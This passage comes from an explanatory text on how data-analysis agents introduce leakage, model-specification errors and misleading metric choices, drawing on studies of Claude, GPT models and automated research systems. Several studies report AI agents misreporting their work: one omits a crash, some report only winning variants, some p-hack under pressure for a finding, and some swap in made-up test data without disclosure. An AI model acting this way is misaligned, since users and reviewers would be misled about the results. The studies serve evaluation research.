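Analysts often replace the single split with cross-validation. They divide the rows into, say, five equal parts called folds, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. Ordinary cross-validation can assign rows to folds at random. With daily data, this may put Tuesday and Thursday in the training set and Wednesday in the test set. The model only has to fill a gap between known days, which is much easier than predicting next week.

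Time-ordered cross-validation, also known as walk-forward testing, always tests on later rows than it trains on. With 100 trading days, it might train on days 1 to 20 and test on days 21 to 40, then train on days 1 to 40 and test on days 41 to 60, and so on to the end:

```
# wrong: days land in folds at random
folds = KFold(5, shuffle=True)

# right: training days come first, with a gap of five before the test
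folds = TimeSeriesSplit(4, gap=5)
```

The gap between the training and test periods matters when a target takes time to become known. Suppose the target is whether a share will close higher five trading days later. The label for day 38 then depends on the price on day 43. If the test fold starts on day 41, a model that trains on day 38 has used a price from the test period.

Marcos López de Prado, who works on quantitative investing, developed purged cross-validation in 2017 to handle such overlaps while using more of the data. It trains on rows from both sides of the test fold, except those whose labels overlap in time with the test labels. If the test fold is days 41 to 60, the test labels depend on prices up to day 65. Purging therefore removes days 36 to 40, whose labels depend on prices in the test period, and days 61 to 65, whose prices helped determine the test labels.

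An embargo then removes another 5% of the data after the test fold, days 66 to 70. Day 66 has no overlapping label, but a ten-day average computed on that day still includes prices from the test period. Rows before the test fold need no embargo because their features use only past data. This leaves 65 days in the training set, compared with 80 in ordinary cross-validation.

Walk-forward testing imitates real use, but its first models train on very little data, and it tests only one path through history. Purged cross-validation trains on more data and gives a test score for every period. A combinatorial version holds out several blocks at a time. With six blocks and two held out each time, there are 15 splits, which combine into five complete test histories and give some idea of how much the score varies.

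But in every fold except the last, purged cross-validation also trains on days after the test period. Kapoor and Narayanan's stricter rule for predicting future outcomes forbids test data from before the training data. If the relationship between features and target changes over the years, training on both sides of the test period gives a model an advantage that no forecaster will have, even after purging has removed the shared prices.

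### Repeated use of one test set

A program can split the data correctly, fit every model on training rows and still inflate its result by using the test set to choose among the models:

```
# wrong: the test set picks the winner and then grades it
best = max(models, key=lambda m: m.score(X_test, y_test))
print(best.score(X_test, y_test))

# right: separate validation rows pick the winner
best = max(models, key=lambda m: m.score(X_valid, y_valid))
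print(best.score(X_test, y_test))
```

If ten models guess independently by coin flip on 100 test rows, each will score 50% on average, give or take about five points. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average. On 10,000 test rows the spread is only half a point, and the best of ten will score about 50.8%. An automated research system that tries hundreds of models is more likely to get a high score by chance.

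*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) argues that choosing a model by its test score isn't leakage, because no knowledge passes from the test data into the training stage. It classes the problem as a bias in the evaluation, caused by multiple comparisons on the same data. The definition used here includes information used to choose a model, so it counts this as leakage. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a model chosen this way may well be the best available and need only a corrected score, whereas a model built on a proxy would be useless even with its score corrected.

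### How much each kind distorts a score

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured many of these errors on 2,047 public datasets with yes/no targets and a median of 1,901 rows. For most types, Roth ran a clean and a leaky version of the same program on the same folds and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

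| Type of leakage | Average rise in AUC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling before the split | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Choosing features on all rows, typical tables | 0.001 | 72 |
| Choosing features on all rows, more than one column per ten rows | 0.018 | 49 |
| Same advertisement in training and test sets | 0.01 | 1 |
| Target encoding on all rows | 0.021 | 1,208 |
| Random split of time-ordered data | 0.023 | 14 |
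| Picking the best of 10 models on the test set | 0.040 | 2,047 |
| Oversampling before the split, 2,000 rows | 0.069 | 206 |
| Oversampling before the split, 50 rows | 0.247 | 206 |

Scaling before the split, the standard textbook example of leakage, has little effect. It raised the AUC by about 0.005 even with only 50 rows. Choosing features before the split has a larger effect when a table has many columns for its number of rows, as in genetics, because some columns will match the labels by chance. With about as many columns as rows, the AUC rose by up to 0.10 on individual datasets. Target encoding has a larger effect than scaling because it uses the labels. It lifts the AUC from 0.5 to 0.875 in the coin-flip example, which has two rows per category. Most real categories have far more rows, which probably explains why Roth's average is so much smaller.

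The effect of copied rows depends on how well the model can memorise. Roth added copies of test rows to the training data and found that naive Bayes and logistic regression, which summarise the data in a few numbers, gained least. Decision trees without a size limit, which can fit every training row exactly, usually gained most. Gains reached about 0.07 in the worst settings.

The average for time-ordered data comes from only 14 datasets, and the AUC rose in just over half of them. For credit card fraud, the AUC rose by 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but by only 0.013 on the full 284,000, after adjusting for the amount of training data. The harm from a random split may range from a lot to none, depending on how quickly behaviour changes. As a control, Roth ran the same comparison on 92 currency datasets, which should contain no exploitable pattern over time, and found a difference of −0.006.

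The figure for picking the best of ten models includes real differences in quality, because Roth compared the winner with a model drawn at random from the same pool. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 88% of the rise at 2,000 rows and 10% at 10,000. This split is rough because it uses the gain from picking the luckiest random seed as a measure of pure luck. That gain falls from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, whereas sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the row count, would bring it down only to about 0.037. Part of the drop may be unrelated to size, since the 0.059 and 0.007 come from different collections of datasets.

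The table does not include proxies because Roth changed how programs split and processed the data, but not which columns the datasets contained. Any proxy would therefore have helped both the clean and the leaky version. An average effect would also not be useful, since a proxy can add almost nothing or, like the bicycle columns, supply the whole answer.

The near-zero results for scaling do not show that every kind of preprocessing is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars that had all reported that complex machine learning beat logistic regression. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with values filled in that way, and the fourth had used proxies for the target. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Filling in missing values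 can leak more than scaling because it can estimate a value from the other columns in the row. If the target is one of those columns, the label leaks into the features.

### How common leakage is

The civil war papers are part of a much larger group. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. People wrote nearly all of these papers before language models could do much of the work.

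Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these totals are a lower bound. Fields use different words for the same mistake, which makes reviews hard to find, and most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The totals also don't show how common leakage is overall, because fields where somebody suspects a problem are more likely to get a review. The share of affected papers in individual reviews ranges from all 17 examined in satellite imaging to 18 of 122 in neuroimaging.

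Trofimova and colleagues checked 2,520 submissions by agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a static checker, which analyses code without running it, to find routes by which test data could reach the training step. It flagged fewer than 10% of the submissions. In 81 of these, it had flagged a training function that never handled the data to be predicted, and in 33, a trivial function with a single input. Without these false alarms, about 4% of the submissions remained flagged.

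That is roughly 100 submissions compared with 114 false alarms, so at least half of the checker's alarms were wrong. The remaining 4% are potential leaks, and some of those scripts may have crashed, since a static check can flag code that doesn't run. The benchmark also made it difficult to mix training data with new data. Agents had to write separate functions for training, preparing the new data and predicting, and the new data appeared only at the second step. An agent that writes a single free-form script has more opportunities to mix them. All three models are also far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, whose rate could be higher or lower.

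Yang and colleagues built the checker used in *ML2B* and had earlier run it on more than 100,000 public notebooks. The larger problem, raised by Apicella and colleagues, is that it considers only the code and not the task, which can produce false alarms. For example, if a company needs predictions for a fixed list of customers whose features it already has, scaling all the rows together uses only available information, but the code looks the same as the textbook mistake.

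The checker can also miss leaks completely. It can't detect that `casual` and `registered` add up to `count`, that a drug implies a diagnosis, that two rows with different numbers belong to one patient, or that somebody ran the script 40 times yesterday and kept the version with the best test score. Stricter software solves only part of this. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, proposes a system that blocks scoring the same test set twice within a session, but acknowledges that the system can't detect a feature that encodes the target under a different name. The bicycle script that keeps both columns would pass, because it fits the model on training rows only and uses the test set once.

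## Errors in specifying the statistical model

A program can use only legitimate features, keep its test rows separate and still fit the wrong model. Specifying a model means deciding which rows to analyse, which variables to include in the formula and what to assume about them. Mistakes in these decisions are especially easy to miss when the aim is to estimate an effect instead of predicting an outcome, because there may be no test score and a wrong coefficient looks much like a correct one.

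Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, traced such mistakes from the plan through the code to the written conclusions. They gave the data behind a published eye study to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that other models had surpassed by December 2026, and compared its work with the original analysis.

### Survival analysis in plain terms

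The eye study is about how long it takes for something to happen. This calls for survival analysis, which is named after studies of death but applies equally to events such as cancelled subscriptions. In such data, the records end before the event has happened to everybody. If a customer joined ten months ago and still subscribes, an analyst knows only that the subscription will last more than ten months. Leaving such customers out, or treating them as if they cancelled today, would make subscriptions look too short. Survival methods include them, but only for as long as the records cover them.

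The Kaplan–Meier method uses this idea to estimate the share of customers who still subscribe after each month, and from that the median time to cancellation. The Cox model compares customers by their *hazard*, the rate at which the event occurs among those who haven't had it yet. A *hazard ratio* of 2 for people who pay monthly means that, on any given day, a remaining monthly payer is about twice as likely to cancel as a remaining annual payer. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

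*Concordance* measures how well a model ranks customers by hazard. Among all pairs of customers where the records show which one cancelled first, it is the share in which the model gave that customer the higher hazard. Like the AUC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Twenty-seven runs on one dataset

In *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years*, Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020) studied 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated these eyes with a series of injections between 2008 and 2020. The researchers measured vision by the number of letters an eye could read on a standard chart, which has five letters to a line. They estimated how long eyes took to reach 70 letters, how long they stayed there and how long they took to decline to 35.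 The hazard ratio for reaching 70 letters was 1.43 for every five extra letters at the start, so eyes that began with better vision got there sooner.

Wu and colleagues used Claude in three modes: Chat, which is conversational and does not run scripts on the user's computer; Code, which does; and Cowork, which has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. In each mode, they tested three levels of guidance. Claude either received only the data and had to propose research questions, received the three outcomes and had to write and carry out its own analysis plan, or received a detailed plan based on the original study. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen runs involved analysing the data, and 17 of those produced results.

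### The 184 missing eyes

The reference analysis of the first outcome includes 5,978 eyes. All six Chat and Code runs that started from the outcomes alone included 5,794, and so did one of the three Cowork runs. Wu and colleagues traced the loss of 184 eyes in the six runs to a strict inequality, a comparison that excludes the boundary value itself. The subscription company could make the same mistake if it wanted to study customers who had stayed for at least a year:

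```
# wrong: drops everybody who has stayed exactly 12 months
customers[customers["months_subscribed"] > 12]

# right: keeps them
customers[customers["months_subscribed"] >= 12]
```

If the company sells annual contracts, 12 may be the most common value in the column, so omitting the equals sign from the comparison could exclude a large group. Medical measurements can also cluster at a cutoff when doctors record them in whole numbers.

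Losing about 3% of the eyes made little difference to the eye study. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. But rows with values on a boundary are not a random sample, so the same error could bias another study more.

When Wu and colleagues asked Claude about the published study in separate sessions, without the data, it correctly gave the cohort size as 5,978, perhaps with the help of a web search. In the analysis runs, it still reported the 5,794 that its code had produced. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that Claude was computing its results instead of reciting them.

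### The same model in other units

Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, where the reference has 1.434. An effect of 7.5% looks far too small next to one of 43%. But these runs measured vision per letter and the reference measured it per five letters. In a Cox model, every extra letter multiplies the hazard by the same factor, so five extra letters multiply it by that factor five times:

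1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 = 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436.

Since 1.075 is rounded, the exact result could lie anywhere from 1.432 to 1.439, a range that includes the reference. The concordance was also 0.749 in all five runs, matching the reference, because changing units doesn't affect how a model ranks the eyes.

Wu and colleagues say the choice of units shows a lack of basic clinical judgment, because eye doctors think in lines of five letters. A doctor who expects that scale could mistake 1.075 for a weak effect, so there is good reason to convert it. But the number is correct for its unit, so it doesn't meet the definition of a silent error.

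*Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* compared ChatGPT and Claude with the statistics package Stata. The two models matched Stata exactly on 92.3% of 624 results. All the mismatches were quartiles, for which the models had used a different but valid definition. For example, the first quartile of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 1.5 if it is defined as the median of the lower half, but 1.75 under the rule used by Excel's standard function.

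### A variable that should have stayed out

Claude included the number of injections in the Cox formula in all eight completed runs with the detailed plan, even though the plan instructed it to leave that variable out and explained why.

Injection counts are risky in a survival model because they grow with time. Suppose two eyes each get one injection a month, and one reaches 70 letters after three months and three injections, the other after twelve months and twelve injections. In a model that uses these totals, more injections will be associated with slower improvement, although both eyes had the same monthly treatment. The total partly measures the time taken to reach 70 letters, much like a proxy for the target in a predictive model.

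One remedy is to split each eye's records into intervals and give each interval the number of injections so far, which statisticians call the counting-process format. The model then compares the two eyes at the same moment, and at three months both have had three injections. The count is still a problem if doctors decide on further injections based on how the eye is doing, because it then reflects the eye's progress, and adjusting for it can hide part of the effect of starting vision.

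In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.219 and 1.264. At the lowest value, the estimated advantage of five extra letters falls from 43% to 22%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the injection count, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other four runs also included the count in the formula and produced ratios between 1.430 and 1.436, almost the same as the reference value. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they built the count or the intervals.

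The runs certainly departed from the plan, but it is less clear that the plan was right. Fu and colleagues list injection number in their abstract among the predictors of reaching 70 letters, with a hazard ratio of 1.12. Wu and colleagues describe it in a footnote as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a reference model that leaves it out.

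### Split intervals and a reversed effect

In one run, Cowork wrote the analysis in Python instead of R, the language of the original script. It split the eyes' records into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference, and reported a concordance of 0.867 instead of 0.749. A higher concordance normally means a better model, so a reader comparing the runs by concordance would have picked this one.

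Finer splitting should be harmless in itself, because two adjoining intervals with the same values contain the same information as one long interval. It does harm when a later step treats every row as a separate eye. Consider three invented eyes:

- Eye A reaches 70 letters after 18 months.
- Eye B has not reached it when its records end after ten years.
- Eye C has not reached it when its records end after two years.

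Suppose the model gives eye C the highest hazard, then A, then B. It has ranked A and B correctly and A and C wrongly, so its concordance is 0.5. Splitting the records into yearly rows and counting each row as an eye gives B nine rows that end later than 18 months and C one. Nine of the ten comparisons with A are now correct, so the concordance is 0.9, although the model's predictions haven't changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated score to the splitting and to differences between software libraries, and this example shows one way the inflation can arise.

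The same run got the direction of an effect wrong. For the second outcome, how long an eye stays at 70 letters or more, it reported that eyes with better starting vision lost their good vision sooner. Wu and colleagues traced this mistake to the faulty code, not to a misreading of the hazard ratio. Such a misreading would be easy to make, because a ratio above 1 is favourable for the first outcome but unfavourable for the second, where the event is a loss of good vision. The written summary described the finding as paradoxical and then explained it confidently. An eye specialist would probably have rechecked the code instead.

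A run could also get the main number right and still reach an unsound conclusion. Another Cowork run estimated a hazard ratio of 1.427 for starting vision, very close to the reference, but concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at getting eyes to 70 letters. The original study found no difference between the drugs on that outcome.

### Good plans and wrong code

All nine plans that Claude wrote for itself chose the Cox and Kaplan–Meier methods and named the main kinds of variable. A supervisor who read only the plans would have had little to correct. But the better plans did not lead to better code:

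- The most precise plan, from a Chat run, specified units of five letters and no injection count. The script treated vision as a set of separate categories instead of a number, and crashed. Claude corrected the script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash.
- The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, also excluded the injection count. The script included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329.
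- The least specific plan, also from a Cowork run, led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

These nine plans show that checking the plan can't replace checking the formula in the code, though they are too few to establish that quality and correctness are unrelated.

The runs with a detailed plan from the investigators show what better instructions can fix. These are the results for the first outcome:

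| | Claude's own plan | Investigators' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced results | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Correct number of eyes | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Hazard ratio within 1% of the reference, in five-letter units | 7 of 9 | 4 of 8 |

The investigators' plan specified which eyes to include, and all but one of the completed runs included the correct number. The exception was the Python run with too many intervals, which had 5,809 eyes. (According to the article's text, every completed run had the correct number, but its run-by-run results show that this one did not.) However, the hazard ratios were wrong more often than under Claude's own plans. With so few runs, this could be chance. It could also be because the plan called for the counting-process format, which required more complicated code. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow instructions to do something more reliably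 than instructions to leave something out, but their evidence is a single excluded variable.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, more cleanly separates the choice of research design from the code that applies it. Nine models chose a design for each of 23 economics studies, then wrote code to apply it to artificial data with the same structure. The code recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, in 15.0% of cases. This rose to 51.5% when the models received the reference design, along with details such as units and rules for the sample.

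Much of the remaining 48.5% was code that didn't run at all. Where a model's code ran under both designs, the reference design raised the success rate from 35.9% to 98.5%. Silent errors were therefore rare once the plan was correct and complete, a more hopeful result than that of Wu and colleagues.

The comparison warrants caution, partly because it leaves out the cases where code failed to run, which were probably the harder ones. Claude-based agents also helped build the reference designs, and the two Claude models gained most from them. On the two newest studies, which the team added later under stricter rules, only the Claude models gained.

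### Checks that nobody asked for

A Cox model normally assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning that each hazard ratio stays the same throughout the study. Suppose good starting vision doubles the rate of improvement in the first year and makes no difference after that. Fitting the model will produce a single ratio between 1 and 2, which is too low for the first year and too high afterwards. Standard software can test the proportional hazards assumption.

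None of the 18 analysis runs included that test, and only one mentioned the assumption. None checked for collinearity either, an overlap between variables that makes their effects hard to separate. These data had some collinearity between the drug and the period of treatment. If most patients in later years get the newer drug, it is hard to tell whether the drug or the year made the difference.

Wu and colleagues then explicitly asked for the checks, and 17 of 18 runs did them, although the article gives this figure for collinearity in one place and for proportional hazards in another. Two runs, both in Code mode with the investigators' plan, also adjusted the model for the violations they found. The agent could evidently do the checks but didn't do them by default, so users should ask for them in the instructions.

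The original analysis had the same weakness. When Wu and colleagues tested the reference models, several important variables, including starting vision, violated the proportional hazards assumption. The reference value of 1.434 is therefore an average of a hazard ratio that changes over time. Wu and colleagues also criticise the original script for treating measurements from the same patient as independent. It is unclear how much this matters, because Fu and colleagues counted 7,802 patients and included only the first eye treated, which suggests one eye per patient. A run that matches the reference also repeats any mistakes in the original analysis.

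Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a result is correct. Wu and colleagues consider Kaplan–Meier estimates a dependable part of the agent's work because all the runs gave nearly the same medians. But the median time that eyes stayed at 70 letters or more was 0.54 years in these runs, compared with the 1.1 years that Fu and colleagues had published. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The runs may have used a different definition of losing good vision, or they may all have made the same mistake.

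The study is also limited because it tested one model on one dataset, which people had already cleaned, with three runs per condition. The modes differed in their tools and sometimes in their programming language, so differences in their results could have several causes. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the original study, which helped them to recognise errors but makes the comparison less independent.

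### Wrong tests and wrong controls

Work in other fields has found similar mistakes in more recent models. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) contains 425 questions from economics, biology and medicine for which an agent has to choose its own statistical test. One question is whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in the data but still fitted a straight line, and it reported a highly significant relationship where a test that uses only the order of the values shows no significant relationship.

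Six invented samples show how large the difference can be:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Second measurement | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The ordinary correlation is 0.998, but it comes entirely from the sixth sample. The rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the order, is −0.03. Rank correlation is not always the better choice, since an extreme value can be real and important. But an analyst who has seen that one point creates the whole result should at least report this.

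Choosing which variables to adjust for is harder, because it depends on what causes what. Analysts who estimate the effect of a policy usually need to control for anything that influences both the policy and the outcome. They should not control for something the policy changes, because this can remove part of the effect they want to measure. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 such questions from political science papers and textbooks. The model named the right research design in 81% of cases but got the full specification right in only 38%. Of the 108 failures, 42 lacked necessary controls and 10 included harmful ones.

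One question was about the effect of gender quotas in parliaments on public health spending. GPT-5.3 used no controls, while the reference adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, including its level of democracy and the foreign aid it received. A country that is becoming more democratic might both adopt a quota and spend more on health, and an analysis without the democracy control would attribute the extra spending to the quota. Controlling for the number of women in parliament would be harmful, however, because a quota is meant to change that number.

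The model did better than the 38% suggests. In 28 of the failures, it gave the wrong technical name to the effect it was estimating. In another 24, it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, but all of these came from textbook exercises on the same programme of home visits to infants. Its estimate fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval in 83% of all cases, and only two estimates showed a clear effect in the wrong direction. Sawarni and colleagues also accept only one specification per question, although the range of defensible choices can be wide. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reran a study of immigration and social policy that many human teams had already analysed. The agent Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications as the humans, but its estimates still broadly agreed with theirs.

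In a simpler part of *CausalVerify*, models wrote code for 100 artificial datasets. Of the 426 scripts that ran, 15.5% failed a lenient check that accepted any estimate within 50% of the reference. About 9% gave a wrong estimate, and the scorer could not find an estimate for the other 6%. With a limit of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

These errors may decline more slowly than others as language models improve. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that stronger models misunderstood the task or chose the wrong variables less often than weaker ones, but still chose or applied the wrong method.

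The most encouraging results come from a newer model that was given more information. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce the findings of 20 published studies of American cancer registry data. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 individual claims to within 5%. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, 251 involved missing or revised data, and only 48, about 2% of all the claims, were the agent's own errors. In 25 of these it departed from the published method, and in 13 it selected the wrong patients, the same kinds of mistake as in the eye study. Unlike most analysts, however, the agent had access to the expected results, because it was given the papers.

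## Errors in choosing metrics, test data and results to report

An analyst can build every variable properly, keep the test rows separate, fit a suitable model and still mislead people by choosing the wrong numbers to compute or report. These choices can't make a program crash, but they can lead readers to misunderstand what a reported number means. A reader may take 99% accuracy as proof that a model is useful, or the best of twenty scores as a fair forecast of how the winning model will perform next month.

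### Accuracy when one outcome is rare

Suppose 10 of the subscription company's 1,000 test customers cancelled, or 1%. A program that answers "no" for everybody is right 990 times, so its accuracy is 99%, and it never finds a customer whom the company could persuade to stay. Compare it with a model that flags 30 customers and catches 8 of the 10:

| | Always "no" | Model that flags 30 |
|---|---|---|
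| Cancellations caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 27% |

An agent that keeps whichever version has the higher accuracy will keep the useless one. Nobody even has to choose accuracy for this to happen. In scikit-learn, a standard Python library for predictive models, it is what `score()` normally returns for a model that predicts categories:

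```
# misleading when few customers cancel: score() returns accuracy
model.score(X_test, y_test)

# shows both kinds of mistake
predicted = model.predict(X_test)
print(recall_score(y_test, predicted), precision_score(y_test, predicted))
```

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) describes a real case in which language models screened about 4,500 articles for a systematic review. Of the four models compared, Gemma 7B had the highest accuracy, 96.17%, but found none of the 172 relevant articles. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 91.8%, but found 82 of them, which is still fewer than half. If missing a relevant article is weighted ten times as heavily as including an irrelevant one, Llama does better than Gemma, with a weighted error total of 1,181 compared with 1,720. Both are small, old models.

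One alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing language models that grade other models' output. A model that always answers "no" scores only 50% on this measure. But balanced accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. A model that is right about 90% of the customers who cancel and 90% of those who stay has a balanced accuracy of 90%. Among the 1,000 customers, it catches 9 cancellations and raises 99 false alarms, so eleven out of twelve alarms are wrong. That may be fine if the company sends each flagged customer an email, but far too expensive if it offers each of them a free year. The right metric depends on what the company will do with the predictions, so it can't be chosen from the data alone.

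### The best of twenty

Even with a good metric, picking the model with the highest test score inflates the result, as the ten coin-flipping models showed. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 test cases. Luck in which cases happen to be in the test set gives each score a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

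If the 20 scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 1.87 standard errors above the average. The winner can therefore expect to show about 82.4%, although it is no better than the other 19. The inflation grows with the number of variants, but slowly:

| Variants tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 81.5% |
| 20 | 82.4% |
| 100 | 83.2% |
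| 1,000 | 84.1% |

Each of the 20 scores is a fair estimate, and the error comes only from the rule for picking one of them. On 1,000 fresh cases, the winner will average 80% again.

Real variants are rarely independent. Two versions of a model that differ in one setting get mostly the same cases right and wrong, so an easy test set raises both scores together. Picking the higher score inflates the result only through luck that the versions don't share. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the best of 20 variants scores about 81.2%.

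People who try 20 models usually know they have done so, but when an agent does it, the user may see only the last version. Agents do this routinely because they tend to keep every change that raises the score. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which is about how AI systems select experiments, points out that a log containing only the winning experiment can't show whether that experiment was selected on evidence or by luck.

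In practice the damage varies. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that enter Kaggle competitions and choose among their candidate models by validation score. In earlier experiments with such agents, choosing by test score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap overstates how often the validation score picked a worse model, because choosing by test score favours models that got lucky on the test set. The AIRA2 system uses one hidden part of the data to guide the search and another for the final choice. Its results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of searching, whereas earlier systems had stalled or got worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scores, not models memorising the data, had caused the earlier decline.

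In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found little inflation in ordinary use. They let agents running on Claude Opus search for good models on eight datasets, then summarised each winning strategy in as few as 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent given only that summary and the training data largely matched the original performance, so the success can't have depended on quirks of the validation set. When agents had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples each, which makes it much harder for a model to score well by chance than in a typical table of a few hundred patients.

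### Choosing a finding by its p-value

The same arithmetic applies to studies that test for an effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A test of a non-existent effect is therefore significant 5% of the time. With six independent tests of non-existent effects, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.

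*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how recent agents use this freedom. It simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and set every effect to zero. Eighteen independent tests would have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result, and the agents could also choose subgroups and control variables. The agents were asked for one compelling, defensible finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

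The code itself was sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new data without any effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. The prompt pressed the agents for a finding, but it also included an instruction to discuss how exploratory that finding was. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

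A finding can still be true when an agent has picked it from several results. In real survey data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.012. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. It chose that analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where the result was at least as significant as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was less significant. Correcting for this preference raised the p-value to 0.030, which is still below 0.05.

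### Two automated research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for all of these problems in systems that carry out a whole machine learning study and write the paper. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, running on language models that are now well out of date. They invented a task so that the systems could not have memorised the answers. The system has to build a model that predicts whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a sequence of coloured shapes. For example, the rule might accept a sequence if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

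In the first experiment, each system had to pick 4 of 20 test datasets, which had random names and were listed in random order with the best previous score for each. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs that produced a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, which made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when the prompt left out the previous scores. This may not be cherry-picking, since a high previous score is also harder to beat. But testing a method mostly on easy data gives little evidence of how well it works on hard data.

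To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly disagrees with the flipped labels, so without leakage its accuracy on that test can't be much above 80% or 70%. They found no case of training on test data in 20 runs per system. (The summary of Kasirzadeh's 2025 talk about the study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, says that the systems do peek at test data, but the published results don't support this.) However, both systems sometimes replaced the test by using a sample of the data or making up a new dataset. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the accuracy limit in five runs after doing this, with scores between 97% and 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory made each kind of replacement once, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would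 have had no reason to doubt a score of 100%.

In the experiment on metrics, neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 consistently reported the higher of two versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours, and errors in the test labels lowered one or the other. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported something else instead, such as the training loss. The choices look arbitrary rather than self-serving, but a metric chosen arbitrarily may still be unsuitable.

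The last experiment produced the clearest fault. Both systems generate several candidate studies and pick one to develop or report, and both can see the test scores when they do. Luo and colleagues took five candidates at a time, ranked from best to worst on every score, and then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate:

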